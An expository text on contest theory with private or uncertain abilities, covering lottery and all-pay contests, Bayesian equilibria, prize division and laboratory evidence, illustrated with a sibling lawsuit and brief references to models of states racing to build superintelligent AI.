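# Contests in which competitors are unsure of each other's strength or position

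## How contests are modelled and what competitors may not know

A contest is a rivalry in which competitors spend effort or money, or risk their safety, to win a prize that not all of them can have. Unlike in an ordinary purchase, the losers do not get back what they spent. Examples include lobbying for a licence, election campaigns, patent races, lawsuits and wars. The economist Gordon Tullock began the formal study of contests in 1967, with the costs of lobbying in mind, and his simple model is still the most common starting point.

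Contests are easiest to model when competitors know each other's strength, but real competitors seldom do. A litigant has only a rough idea of the other side's case, and a laboratory cannot see its rival's unpublished work. This uncertainty can make competitors try harder or give up sooner, and in a race for a dangerous technology it can change how much safety they sacrifice. To work out the direction of these effects, one first needs the standard models and their results for competitors who know each other's strength.

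### The parts of a contest

Suppose a sister and a brother go to court over a house worth $100,000. They are the players, and the house is the prize, with value V. Their effort is their legal preparation, measured in days of competent work, x for her and y for him. Each side's unit cost c is what one such day costs. If her lawyer does four times as much work per dollar as his, her unit cost is a quarter of his and, in the theory's terms, she has the higher ability. The contest success function is the rule that turns x and y into each side's chance of winning.

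A model can represent ability as a low cost of effort or as a high value for the prize. When costs are linear, the two are equivalent because behaviour depends only on V/c, the value of the prize divided by the cost of a unit of effort. For example, a player who values the prize at 100 and whose effort costs 4 a day behaves exactly like one who values it at 25 and whose effort costs 1 a day.

Technology races have the same parts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that compete to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. The prize is geopolitical supremacy. A "capability gap" measures how far one state is ahead of the other in computing power, research progress and national income. To move faster, the states spend money and also cut back on precautions, which slow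 the work down. The model also includes two quantities that an ordinary lawsuit lacks. Disaster risk is the probability that the race ends in an accident that harms everyone. Enmity is how much worse a competitor finds a rival's safe success than its own.

### Three rules for who wins

Under the simplest success function, the competitor who exerts the most effort is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay contest, or an all-pay auction, because it works like an auction in which the losing bidders also pay their bids.

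In a lottery contest, the winner depends partly on luck. The sister's chance of winning is her share of total effort, x/(x + y), as if each day of work earned one ticket in a draw. If she puts in 30 days and he puts in 10, she has a three in four chance of winning.

In the logistic form, each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides rather than on their shares. The sister wins with probability e^(mx)/(e^(mx) + e^(my)), where m is the decisiveness of the contest. At m = 0, each side has an even chance whatever either does. With a lead of 0.1, her chance is 52 per cent at m = 1, 73 per cent at m = 10 and over 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay contest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply this rule to the performance of two states, defined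 as a state's capability minus the safety it chooses to keep. They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas and high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that peace is never stable under the share rule, where the chance of winning depends on each side's share of total spending. If neither side spends anything, the smallest outlay raises the spender's chance from one half to certainty. Under the logistic rule, which depends on the difference in spending, the same outlay raises that chance only slightly, so both sides may rationally spend nothing, or one may submit by spending nothing. In one of his examples of the logistic rule, the stronger player values the prize at 400 and the weaker at 100. The stronger spends about 66, and the weaker spends nothing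 but still has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning.

### When everyone knows everyone's ability

In the lottery contest the sister's expected payoff is V·x/(x + y) − c·x. One more day of work raises it by V·y/(x + y)² and costs c, so she should stop adding days when the two are equal. Solving for x gives her best response to any effort y of her brother's:

x = √(V·y/c) − y

If the brother's effort y is V/c or more, she does best to stay out. Below that, her best response rises with y until y = V/(4c), then falls. At the peak her own effort is also V/(4c), so she works hardest against a rival whose effort equals hers. This is because extra work changes the outcome most when the two sides are close. When the brother does almost nothing, she has nearly won already and another day of work adds little. If he instead files a great deal of paperwork, another day hardly changes her share.

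The brother has a best response of the same shape. Where the two are consistent with each other, each player's effort is

x_i = V·c_j/(c_i + c_j)²

where c_i is the player's own unit cost and c_j the rival's. The table holds the sister's cost at 1 and the prize at 100 and varies only the brother's strength.

| Brother's unit cost | Sister's effort | Brother's effort | Sister's chance of winning |
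|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24.9 | 27.7 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 64 | 20% |

A sister competing against her brother tries hardest when he is as strong as she is. She tries almost as hard when he is slightly stronger, and much less when he is far weaker. If he is four times as strong as she is, her effort falls by over a third from its peak, to the same level as if he were a quarter as strong.

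Contests in which the highest effort wins have no such settled efforts. If the brother knew that his sister would put in exactly ten days, he would put in slightly more, she would respond in kind, and their efforts would rise until one of them gave up. The other would then cut back to a token effort, and the process would start again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose their efforts at random. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Dziubiński and Jahn, 2023) restates this classic result, which goes back to Arye Hillman and John Riley. Let v1 be the stronger player's value for the prize and v2 the weaker's, both measured in units of effort. The stronger player picks an effort uniformly at random between 0 and v2. The weaker player puts in no effort with probability 1 − v2/v1 and otherwise picks in the same way as the stronger player. Average effort is therefore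 v2/2 for the stronger player and v2²/(2·v1) for the weaker.

These odds make each side indifferent among its options. With values of 100 for her and 25 for him, any effort between 0 and 25 gives him an expected payoff of zero and her an expected payoff of 75. He stays out three times in four, and on average she works 12.5 days and he works about 3. If both had valued the house at 100, each would have worked 50 days on average, and their combined effort would have equalled the value of the house.

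Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for the fall in effort that occurs when competitors know they are unequal. The usual account is that the underdog sees little hope of winning and tries less hard, so the favourite can ease off too. In an all-pay contest, if the stronger player's value rises from 100 to 400 while the weaker player's stays at 100, the weaker player's average effort falls from 50 to 12.5, but the stronger player's stays the same.

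The discouragement effect is not a reliable general rule, though. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) examined the commonly used contests in which players choose definite efforts rather than randomizing, and found only one, up to a change of notation, that fits the usual account exactly. In others, inequality raises total effort, or its effect depends on how the players are made unequal. The lottery contest is an example of the latter. When two players compete for a prize worth V and have unit costs of effort c1 and c2, total effort is V/(c1 + c2). If the prize is worth 100 and both costs are 1, total effort is 50. It stays at 50 if the costs change to 0.5 and 1.5, which keeps the average cost the same. But it falls to 37.5 if the costs stay at 1 and the players instead value the prize at 150 and 50, which keeps the average value the same.

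The evidence is just as mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which the presence of a superstar worsened other competitors' performance in golf and chess, and others in which it improved performance in sprinting and swimming. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, ran lottery contests in the laboratory, where theory predicts that people will invest less against a stronger or a weaker opponent than against an equal one. Subjects did so only against a stronger opponent. March and Sahm can explain this with a simple model in which people dislike disappointment, which gives a favourite a reason to keep working that is missing from the formula.

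### Four things a competitor may not know

Each of these benchmarks assumes that both sides know V, c1 and c2. A competitor's knowledge can be incomplete in several ways, and the consequences differ.

A competitor may not know its rival's ability, the fixed strength that the rival brings to the contest. For example, a brother in a legal dispute with his sister may not know how good her lawyer is.

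A competitor may not know its rival's progress. Unlike ability, position changes during the race, and a firm can know how many engineers and chips a competitor has without knowing whether last month's experiment worked. In the AI race modelled in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. Hidden progress matters even between equally able competitors. In Hinnosaar's *Optimal sequential contests* (2018), all players are identical and know it, and the only question is whether later movers can see how much effort earlier ones have already put in.

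A competitor may also not know its own ability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build the first powerful AI, gives a good reason for this. It argues that organisations knew their resources well enough, but did not know how hard AI would be or which route would lead there, so they could not tell how much those resources would help. A decade of progress has probably reduced that ignorance in AI, but it is still a fair description of any field before its first success.

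Competitors also don't know how luck will affect the result. If they all shared their private information, they would know each other's abilities and progress but would still be uncertain about luck, because a weaker competitor sometimes wins a lottery contest even when everyone is fully informed. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017) describes the two kinds of uncertainty together as a "double uncertainty" that makes lottery contests with hidden abilities much harder to solve than auctions, in which the highest bid is sure to win. Applied work can easily blur the distinction between missing information and luck. Roussel and colleagues label one variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their model it works much like low decisiveness, by weakening the link between leading and winning.

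A competitor can be uncertain in any of these ways and still hold correct beliefs about the odds. Suppose half of all opponents are strong. A player who puts the chance of meeting a strong one at one half is correct, even though he will often hope for a weak opponent and meet a strong one. A player who puts it at one in ten is mistaken, and so is an overconfident player, who overrates his own strength. The standard theory covers players who are uncertain but have the odds right, so mistaken beliefs need a separate treatment.

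### Types, common priors and equilibrium

Game theorists model hidden ability by treating each competitor's ability, called its type, as drawn from a probability distribution. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. All competitors agree on the distribution and know that they agree, which makes it a common prior, so they differ only in what else they know.

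Armstrong and colleagues compared three information regimes, which Emery-Xu and colleagues adopted and which recur throughout the literature on dangerous races. Under public information, everyone knows everyone's ability. Under private information, each competitor knows its own ability but only the distribution of its rivals' abilities. Under no information, competitors know neither their rivals' ability nor their own.

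With private information, a competitor cannot simply choose the best response to its rival's effort, because that effort depends on the rival's type, which it cannot see. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a plan of action for every possible type such that no type can gain by departing from it, given correct beliefs about the distribution of types. Each type compares its options by their expected payoffs, averaged over the rival's possible types.

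To illustrate this with the lawsuit, suppose each sibling has a cost per day of 1 (strong) or 4 (weak) with equal probability, independently of the other, and keep the prize at 100 and the lottery rule. In equilibrium, a strong sibling plans 20.5 days and a weak one about 5.1. For a strong sister, one more day is worth about 1.22 against a strong brother and about 0.78 against a weak one. The average is 1, which equals her cost per day, so she has no reason to change her plan. For a weak sister, the average is 4, which also equals her cost per day.

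The three regimes give these efforts:

| What the siblings know | Strong type's effort | Weak type's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Public information, rival strong | 25 | 4 |
| Public information, rival weak | 16 | 6.25 |
| Private information | 20.5 | 5.1 |
| No information | 10 | 10 |

Under private information, a competitor of either type chooses an effort midway between the two they would choose if they knew their rival's type. If the siblings must commit before learning even their own costs, they plan for the average cost of 2.5, and both put in 10 days however strong they turn out to be. With a continuous range of possible abilities rather than two, a competitor's plan is a curve that assigns an effort to every ability, and its shape depends heavily on whether the highest effort is sure to win.

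## Contests won by the highest effort, with private abilities

Suppose the judge always awards the house to the sibling whose lawyer did more work, and neither sibling knows how much the other wants it. Wanting the house more counts as having higher ability, so this is a contest with private abilities. The economist Robert Weber found its equilibrium in 1985, and Amann and Leininger (1996) proved in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* that it is the only one when there are two players.

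### Deriving the equilibrium

Let n players compete for one prize. Each player's value v for the prize is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of the other players' values. Each unit of effort reduces a player's payoff by 1. We look for a plan b(v), shared by all players, in which effort rises with v.

Suppose the rivals all follow this plan, and a player with value v considers exerting the effort b(z) that the plan assigns to some value z. She beats a given rival if his value is below z, which has probability z, so she beats all n − 1 rivals with probability z^(n−1). Her expected payoff is

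v·z^(n−1) − b(z)

If she raises z slightly, her expected winnings grow at the rate (n−1)·v·z^(n−2) and her cost grows at the rate b′(z). At her best choice the two rates are equal. In equilibrium her best choice must be the effort that the plan assigns to her own value, so we can set z = v:

b′(v) = (n−1)·v^(n−1)

A player who places no value on the prize exerts no effort, so b(0) = 0. Integrating from there gives

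b(v) = ((n−1)/n)·v^n

With two players this is v²/2. No other effort gives her a higher payoff, because with this plan her payoff changes with z at the rate (n−1)·z^(n−2)·(v − z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v.

Amann and Leininger also give a formula for two players whose values come from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. A player's effort equals the chance that the rival has a lower value, multiplied by the rival's average value in that case. A sister with a value of 0.8 therefore exerts an effort of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

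### Two siblings with numbers

Now measure the siblings' values in days of legal work, from 0 to 100, so that each of them works v²/200 days.

| Value of the house | Days of work | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 80 | 32 | 80% | 32 |
| 60 | 18 | 60% | 18 |
| 40 | 8 | 40% | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 20% | 2 |

If the sister's value is 80 and her brother's is 60, she works 32 days, he works 18, and she gets the house. She gains 48 and he loses 18. If his value were 90, he would work 40.5 days and she would lose 32. Averaged over all the values her brother might have, she gains 32. Her expected gain falls to 31.5 if she works 24.5 days, as someone with a value of 70 would, or 40.5 days, as someone with a value of 90 would.

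Players with low values nearly drop out. Someone with a value of 20 wins less from a victory than someone with a value of 80 and is also less likely to win, and the two disadvantages multiply. As a result, a player with a quarter of the value does a sixteenth of the work. In the two-player contest, the half of players with values below 50 contribute only an eighth of all effort. More rivals make the drop steeper:

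| Number of players | Effort at value 50 | Effort at value 90 | Effort at value 100 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 90 | 81.8 |

Only players with values above about 93 work harder against nine rivals than against one. Total effort still rises, because a contest with more players is more likely to include someone with a very high value.

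### Why total effort equals the second-highest value

Averaging b(v) over all values and summing over the n players gives an average total effort of (n−1)/(n+1), which is also the average second-highest value among the players. This equality is an example of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Roger Myerson proved in 1981.

In any contest or auction, a player whose value rises slightly could keep her effort the same and gain a little more whenever she wins, so her expected payoff rises at a rate equal to her chance of winning. If two formats both give the prize to the player with the highest value, each player has the same chance of winning in both. If a player with a value of zero also earns nothing in either format, each player has the same expected payoff in both and must therefore spend the same on average.

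One such format is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding their true values, so the seller receives the second-highest value. Average total spending in the all-pay contest must therefore equal the average second-highest value, even though everyone pays.

With two siblings, total effort averages 33.3 days and the house is worth 66.7 days to the winner on average, so effort uses up half of the house's value to the winner. With ten players, it uses up nine-tenths.

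### Why effort is no longer random

Siblings who know each other's values randomise their effort to stay unpredictable, but they don't need to when values are private. The sister always works 32 days when her value is 80, but her brother cannot predict her effort because he cannot see her value.

Amann and Leininger proved that as uncertainty about the values disappears, the distribution of efforts converges to the one that randomising players produce when they know each other's values. Suppose both siblings' values are almost certainly near 100, so that the chance of a value below v is (v/100)^99. The equilibrium effort is then 99·(v/100)^100 days. A sibling with a value of 98 works about 13 days, one with 99.3 works 49 days, and one with 100 works 99 days. An observer who thought that both siblings valued the house at exactly 100 would see efforts scattered between 0 and 99 days and take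 them for random.

Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, solved the contest for any finite number of possible abilities. They found that competitors still randomise their effort, with a separate range of efforts for each ability. The ranges touch but don't overlap, so a stronger competitor always beats a weaker one.

In the lottery example, the strong and weak siblings had costs of 1 and 4 a day and competed for a prize of 100. If the highest effort wins instead, a weak sibling picks any effort between 0 and 12.5 days, and a strong one any effort between 12.5 and 62.5. A weak sibling who works 12.5 days wins half the time, but his effort costs 50, so he does no better than by staying out. A strong sibling expects a payoff of 37.5 at either end of her range.

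On average, the strong sibling works 37.5 days and the weak one 6.25. In the lottery contest, they planned 20.5 and 5.1 days. Strong siblings work much harder when the highest effort is sure to win because they might face another strong sibling, whom they can beat only by working more.

### One prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how the organiser of a competition should divide £100 between a first and a second prize. He suggested a ratio of three to one but did not say what the organiser was trying to achieve. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), Moldovanu and Sela answered the question for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort.

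In their model each player's cost parameter c is private. The highest effort wins the first prize, the second-highest wins the second prize, and so on. One of Moldovanu and Sela's examples has three players whose costs per unit are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With a budget of 100, their formulas give these efforts:

| Cost per unit of effort | One prize of 100 | Two prizes of 50 |
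|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 154.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.75 | 30.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Average total for three players | 136 | 116 |

A second prize encourages weaker players, who have little hope of coming first. But the ablest players try less hard, because they still win a prize if one rival beats them. Moldovanu and Sela proved that when the cost of effort is linear, the effort lost among the able always outweighs the effort gained among the rest, whatever the distribution of abilities. The same is true when the cost is concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs less than the one before.

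The result can change when costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. An able player who already works long hours then adds little in response to a larger first prize, while weaker players, whose extra hours still cost them little, add more in response to a second prize. If effort x costs c·x² in the three-player example, the best division is about 63 for the first prize and 37 for the second, but this raises total effort by only about 4 per cent compared with a single prize. An entry fee, which would keep the weakest players out, lowers total effort in this example.

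Whether the organiser should want more effort depends on what the effort produces. If it is wasteful, as lobbying often is, the organiser should make the prizes equal when players' costs are linear in effort and there are at most two prizes.

The case for a single prize depends partly on players being uncertain about each other's ability. If they all have the same known ability and linear costs, total effort is the same however the organiser divides the prize money. Dana Sisak therefore conjectured that several prizes might be best when there are only a few possible abilities. Baranski and Goel proved instead that if players' abilities come from the same distribution and costs are linear or concave, any uncertainty about ability makes a single prize strictly best.

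Making the lower prizes more unequal raises total effort less reliably. With six players, each either strong or weak, and linear costs, moving money from the fifth prize to the fourth raises total effort only if the chance that a player is weak is below 40 per cent. Above that, the effort lost by discouraging weak players exceeds the effort gained by encouraging strong ones.

### When one player is believed to be stronger

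So far all players have drawn their abilities from the same distribution. Now suppose everyone knows that the sister probably wants the house more than her brother does. In an example that Amann and Leininger solved, her value behaves like the highest of five random draws between 0 and 100, and his like the highest of two. Her value averages 83 and his 67, but each still knows only their own. Their solution implies these efforts:

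| Value of the house | Sister's effort | Brother's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| 80 | 16.9 | 37.7 |
| 100 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

The brother makes no effort if his value is 37.5 or less, which happens 14 per cent of the time. Above about 39, he works harder than his sister would at the same value, except at the very top, where they work equally hard. He expects a strong opponent, so a modest effort would rarely win. She expects a weaker one and needs less effort. A reputation for strength therefore lets a player with a middling value work less.

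It also means that the house can go to the sibling who values it less. A brother with a value of 70 works 24.5 days and beats a sister with a value of 80. Revenue equivalence therefore fails. Total effort averages 59.4 days, whereas an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid would raise 62.5.

Contests are much harder to solve when players hold unequal beliefs about each other's abilities. Amann and Leininger solved the two-player case by working out which ability level of one player exerts the same effort as each ability level of the other. For contests with several rounds, economists know exact solutions in only a few simple cases. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, trained neural networks to compete against copies of themselves. They first checked the results against models with known solutions, then found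 approximate equilibria in new ones, including an elimination contest between players with unequal distributions of ability. Since a trained strategy might not be an equilibrium, they also developed a method to estimate how much a player could gain by departing from it.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, Noussair and Silver (2006) had groups of six people bid for a single prize that each valued privately. If bidders care only about their average payoff, an all-pay auction should in theory raise as much as one in which only the winner pays. The all-pay auction raised significantly more than a similar winner-pay experiment, and more than the equilibrium amount. Bids moved closer to equilibrium over time, so inexperience probably explains some of the excess.

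Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested the theory of optimal prizes on groups of four players with private abilities. In equilibrium effort rises smoothly with ability, but many low-ability subjects did little or nothing, while high-ability subjects worked too hard. These errors offset each other, so on average the subjects behaved as the theory predicts. An organiser who looked only at average effort would not notice that a few people were doing too much of the work.

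Müller and Schotter can explain this split by assuming loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Loss aversion can make weak players drop out, because they usually exert effort and win nothing. Overwork is harder to explain. Suppose that in the two-sibling contest a day lost hurts twice as much as a day gained pleases, and that each sibling counts gains and losses from where they stood before the contest. In the new equilibrium, a sibling with a value of 20 works 1.1 days instead of 2, and one with a value of 80 works 26.7 days instead of 32. Only a sibling with a value of 100 works as much as before, and nobody works more. The simplest form of loss aversion therefore explains the dropouts in a two-player contest but not the workaholics.

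## Contests decided partly by luck, with private abilities

When the highest effort always wins, a competitor who knows only the distribution of her rival's ability just needs to work out the chance that he is weaker. In a lottery contest, she also has to consider how much effort each of his possible types would exert, because each amount changes her odds differently. This makes lottery contests with private abilities much harder to solve.

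### Why there is rarely a formula

As in the lottery contest with known abilities, one more unit of the sister's effort x raises her chance of winning by y/(x + y)², where y is her brother's effort. If she cannot see his ability, she averages this amount over the efforts of his possible types, and she should stop when the average equals her unit cost c divided by the value V of the prize:

average of y/(x + y)² = c/V

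If the brother has only one possible type, she can solve this equation for x to get her best-response curve. If he has two, the left side is a sum of two fractions with different denominators. If his ability can lie anywhere in a range, the left side is an integral that contains his whole plan, which depends on hers.

In the contest won by the highest effort, the sister's chance of winning came directly from the distribution of values. This is not the case in the lottery contest. According to *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), nobody had found a formula even for the simplest version, in which all players draw their values from the same distribution. Economists therefore rely on special cases or numerical methods. *An approximate solution to rent seeking contests with private information* offers an approximation for players with unequal distributions, where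 the exact problem quickly becomes intractable.

### Two possible abilities

One special case has an exact solution. The prize is worth 1, and each sibling has a unit cost of 1 (strong) or 2 (weak) with equal probability, independently of the other. Let s be the strong type's effort and w the weak type's.

A strong sister meets a strong brother half the time, in which case another unit of effort raises her chance of winning by s/(s + s)² = 1/(4s). Otherwise she meets a weak one, and it raises her chance by w/(s + w)². The condition for a strong type is therefore

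1/(8s) + w/(2(s + w)²) = 1

and the condition for a weak type is

1/(8w) + s/(2(s + w)²) = 2

Multiplying the first equation by s and the second by w makes both left sides 1/8 + sw/(2(s + w)²). The right sides must then also be equal, so s = 2w. Then sw/(s + w)² = 2/9, and s = 1/8 + 1/9 = 17/72.

| Type | Effort | Amount spent | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (cost 1) | 17/72 ≈ 0.236 | 0.236 | 58% | 0.347 |
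| Weak (cost 2) | 17/144 ≈ 0.118 | 0.236 | 42% | 0.181 |

A strong sister's expected payoff would fall to 0.324 if she cut her effort to 0.15, and to 0.322 if she raised it to 0.35.

Both types spend the same amount of money, but the strong type gets twice as much work for it. The weak type therefore still has a real chance of winning. If the highest effort always won, a weak sibling would win only a quarter of the time.

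Malueg and Yates (2004), in *Sent Seeking With Private Values*, solved a more general version with two possible values for the prize, in which the siblings' abilities can also be correlated. They found that players compete less aggressively when the contest is more likely to be lopsided. The same algebra shows why. Let q be the chance that the two siblings have the same ability, and let k be the weak type's cost divided by the strong type's. Each type then spends this share of the prize:

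q/4 + (1 − q)·k/(1 + k)²

The first term comes from contests between equals, who would each spend a quarter of the prize if they knew they were equal. The second comes from contests between unequal competitors, which justify less spending.

| Chance that abilities match | Weak type's cost is 2 times as high | 4 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.247 | 0.241 | 0.233 |
| 50% | 0.236 | 0.205 | 0.166 |
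| 10% | 0.225 | 0.169 | 0.099 |

If the siblings expect to be equals, for example because they both hired lawyers from the same firm, differences in ability hardly affect their spending. If they expect to be mismatched, they spend less than half as much when their costs differ tenfold as when they differ twofold.

The algebra is this simple only because strong and weak types are equally common. If one in five siblings is strong, the ratio of the two efforts solves a cubic equation, and the weak type spends slightly more than the strong one (0.245 against 0.231) because it is more likely to face a rival of equal ability. With three equally common types whose costs are 1, 2 and 4, the efforts have to be found numerically, and the types spend 0.212, 0.231 and 0.207 respectively. The middle type spends most because its rival's ability is never far from its own.

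### Whether an equilibrium exists and whether there is only one

Most of these contests have no formula for the equilibrium, so economists need to know that one exists. Fey's *Rent-seeking contests with incomplete information* (2008) showed that a contest between two players with private costs has an equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) credits Christian Ewerhart with proving that the equilibrium is unique for a broad class of contests that includes the lottery.

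*Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* (Ewerhart and Quartieri, 2019) gives the most general results. It allows any finite number of possible situations, and players may be uncertain about values, costs, budgets or the success function. An equilibrium exists if each additional unit of effort has the same effect as the last or a smaller one, and costs at least as much, and if every player always has a positive budget.

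The condition about money matters because the smallest effort wins a lottery contest for certain if nobody else makes any. Suppose each sibling values the house at either 100 or 10, with equal probability, and a brother who values it at 10 has no money, so he can't make any effort. If neither sibling makes any effort, the judge tosses a coin. A sister who values the house at 10 has no reason to compete with a brother who values it at 100. But if he has no money, even a minute of work wins her the house, while doing nothing leaves her with the coin toss. She wants to do as little as possible but more than nothing, and there is no smallest positive amount. Ewerhart and Quartieri proved that no equilibrium exists in this case.

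A small change to the rules restores it. If the judge gives the house to the only sibling with money when neither makes an effort, the sister who values it at 10 does nothing and the siblings who value it at 100 each work 12.5 days, half of what they would work if each knew that the other also valued it at 100. A player who may have no real rival makes less effort, so the same method can handle contests in which nobody knows how many competitors there are.

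To prove that the equilibrium is unique, Ewerhart and Quartieri assume that each player's value for the prize is the product of a factor common to all players and a factor that only that player knows. This covers independent values, correlated values, and a prize worth the same to everyone whose exact value nobody knows. It excludes many cases in which a player's value depends partly on what the others know.

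Their proof is by contradiction. If there were two equilibria, everyone's plan could be moved in a straight line from the first to the second. Nobody gains by starting to move from the first equilibrium or by moving back from the second, so the players' combined marginal gain from moving forward would be zero or negative at the start and zero or positive at the end. But this gain falls throughout the move, because each player's extra effort has diminishing effects, so there cannot be two equilibria.

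The two-type solution above is therefore the only equilibrium, even if the siblings can follow different plans or choose their efforts at random. Uniqueness also makes numerical solutions more useful, because a program that finds an equilibrium has found the only one.

These guarantees weaken when the contest is more decisive. Economists often vary decisiveness by replacing each effort x with x^r in the lottery formula. The guarantees hold for r up to 1. Above 1, the only proven result is that an equilibrium exists in which players may randomise. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* nevertheless used a learning algorithm to calculate non-random strategies at r = 1.5.

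### When only the mean and variance matter

Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, took a different approach. They replaced the lottery formula with one that is easier to solve. If the players exert efforts x and y, the first wins with probability

1/2 + (x − y)·(g − b(x + y) + a·x·y)

Here g is the effect of the first unit of effort, b determines how quickly the effect diminishes, and a determines how one player's lead affects the other. An extra unit of x raises the first player's chance of winning by

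g − 2bx + a·x² − a·(x − y)²

The last term contains the square of the gap between the two efforts. If a is positive, effort has less effect when the players are far apart, so a leader who pulls further ahead discourages the other. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression. If a is negative, effort has more effect when the players are far apart, which they call empowerment. In a patent race, strong patents let a leading firm shut its rival out of a line of research, which is suppression. If the leader's discoveries leak quickly, its research makes the rival's work more productive, which is empowerment.

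Now suppose each player has a private unit cost c, drawn from a common distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let m be the average effort of the rival. Setting the average effect of an extra unit equal to c gives

x = (g − a·(average of y²) − c) / (2(b − a·m))

Effort falls in a straight line as cost rises, and the rival's plan enters only through the average of y and of y². Since the rival's effort is also a straight line in cost, these two averages depend only on the mean and variance of costs. Average effort is then the solution to

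2b·m − a·m² = g − μ − a·σ²/(4(b − a·m)²)

Under suppression, more variance lowers the right side, and average effort falls. Under empowerment it rises. Greater variance makes large gaps between the players more likely, and a large gap weakens the effect of effort in the first case and strengthens it in the second. At a = 0 the variance has no effect. With b and g both equal to 1 and a mean cost of 0.5, average effort per player is:

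| Possible costs | Suppression (a = 1) | Neutral (a = 0) | Empowerment (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | 0.279 | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.264 | 0.250 | 0.231 |

Costs spread evenly between about 0.15 and 0.85 have the same variance as the costs in the second row, so they produce the same average effort.

The formula stops working if suppression is strong enough to make high-cost players give up. The remaining players may then compete harder. In one example by Sorokin and Matros, strengthening suppression first lowers average effort, then raises it once only about a third of players are still active. The formula for the winning chance can also give numbers below 0 or above 1 when efforts are very unequal, so it is safest for players who are fairly evenly matched.

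Sorokin and Matros point out that the lottery contest is always suppressive, but more variance can still raise effort in a lottery. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 1, and each has a unit cost of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Each player's average effort is 0.292, compared with 0.25 if both costs are known to be 1. If instead costs are 1 and each player values the prize at 0.5 or 1.5, average effort is 0.219. Variation in values lowers effort here, as Malueg and Yates found, but variation in costs raises it. Halving a player's cost adds more effort than raising it by half takes away, whereas in the contest of Sorokin and Matros the two changes cancel out.

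### What people do in the laboratory

In *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information*, Brookins and Ryvkin (2013) compared groups of two and four players who faced equal known costs, unequal known costs or private costs. In theory, hiding costs should affect behaviour differently in pairs than in larger groups. The results only partly matched the theory.

Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista (2025), in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, measured how far people overspend. They had 176 students play 30 rounds of a lottery contest in pairs. One player invested first, and the other saw the amount before responding. In one version, both players valued the prize at 500 points. In the other two, each player's value was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 900, and values were public in one and private in the other. Because the players invest in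 turn, the contest has an exact solution even when values are private. The table shows average investments in the last 15 rounds, when the students had some experience.

| Version | First player: actual | First player: equilibrium | Second player: actual | Second player: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values, public | 251 | 125 | 208 | 125 |
| Unequal values, public | 243 | 138 | 208 | 89 |
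| Unequal values, private | 240 | 128 | 198 | 104 |

With private values, both players invested nearly twice the equilibrium amount, down from more than two and a half times that amount in the first 15 rounds, so they learned slowly. Because they overspent, each player gained only about 55 points per round on average in the last 15 rounds, compared with about 170 in equilibrium.

Players overspent just as much when both could see the values as when the values were hidden. The second player also invested too much, despite knowing exactly how much the rival had invested and only having to choose the best reply. This is further evidence that uncertainty was not the main cause.

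First players seem instead to have followed a simple rule, investing on average about half of what the prize was worth to them. Under this rule, weak players overinvest the most in proportion to the equilibrium. In the private version, a first player who values the prize at 100 invests about 6 points in equilibrium but 50 under the rule, eight times as much. At a value of 500 the figures are 133 and 250, and at 900 they are 252 and 450. But the excess in points grows with the value of the prize, from 44 to 198.

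Whatever the prize was worth to them, second players mostly either invested so little that their chance of winning was below 10 per cent, or invested the same as the first player or slightly more. In contests won by the highest effort, Müller and Schotter saw a similar split between people who gave up and people who worked too hard, but there the split depended on ability.

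## Whether revealing abilities raises or lowers total effort

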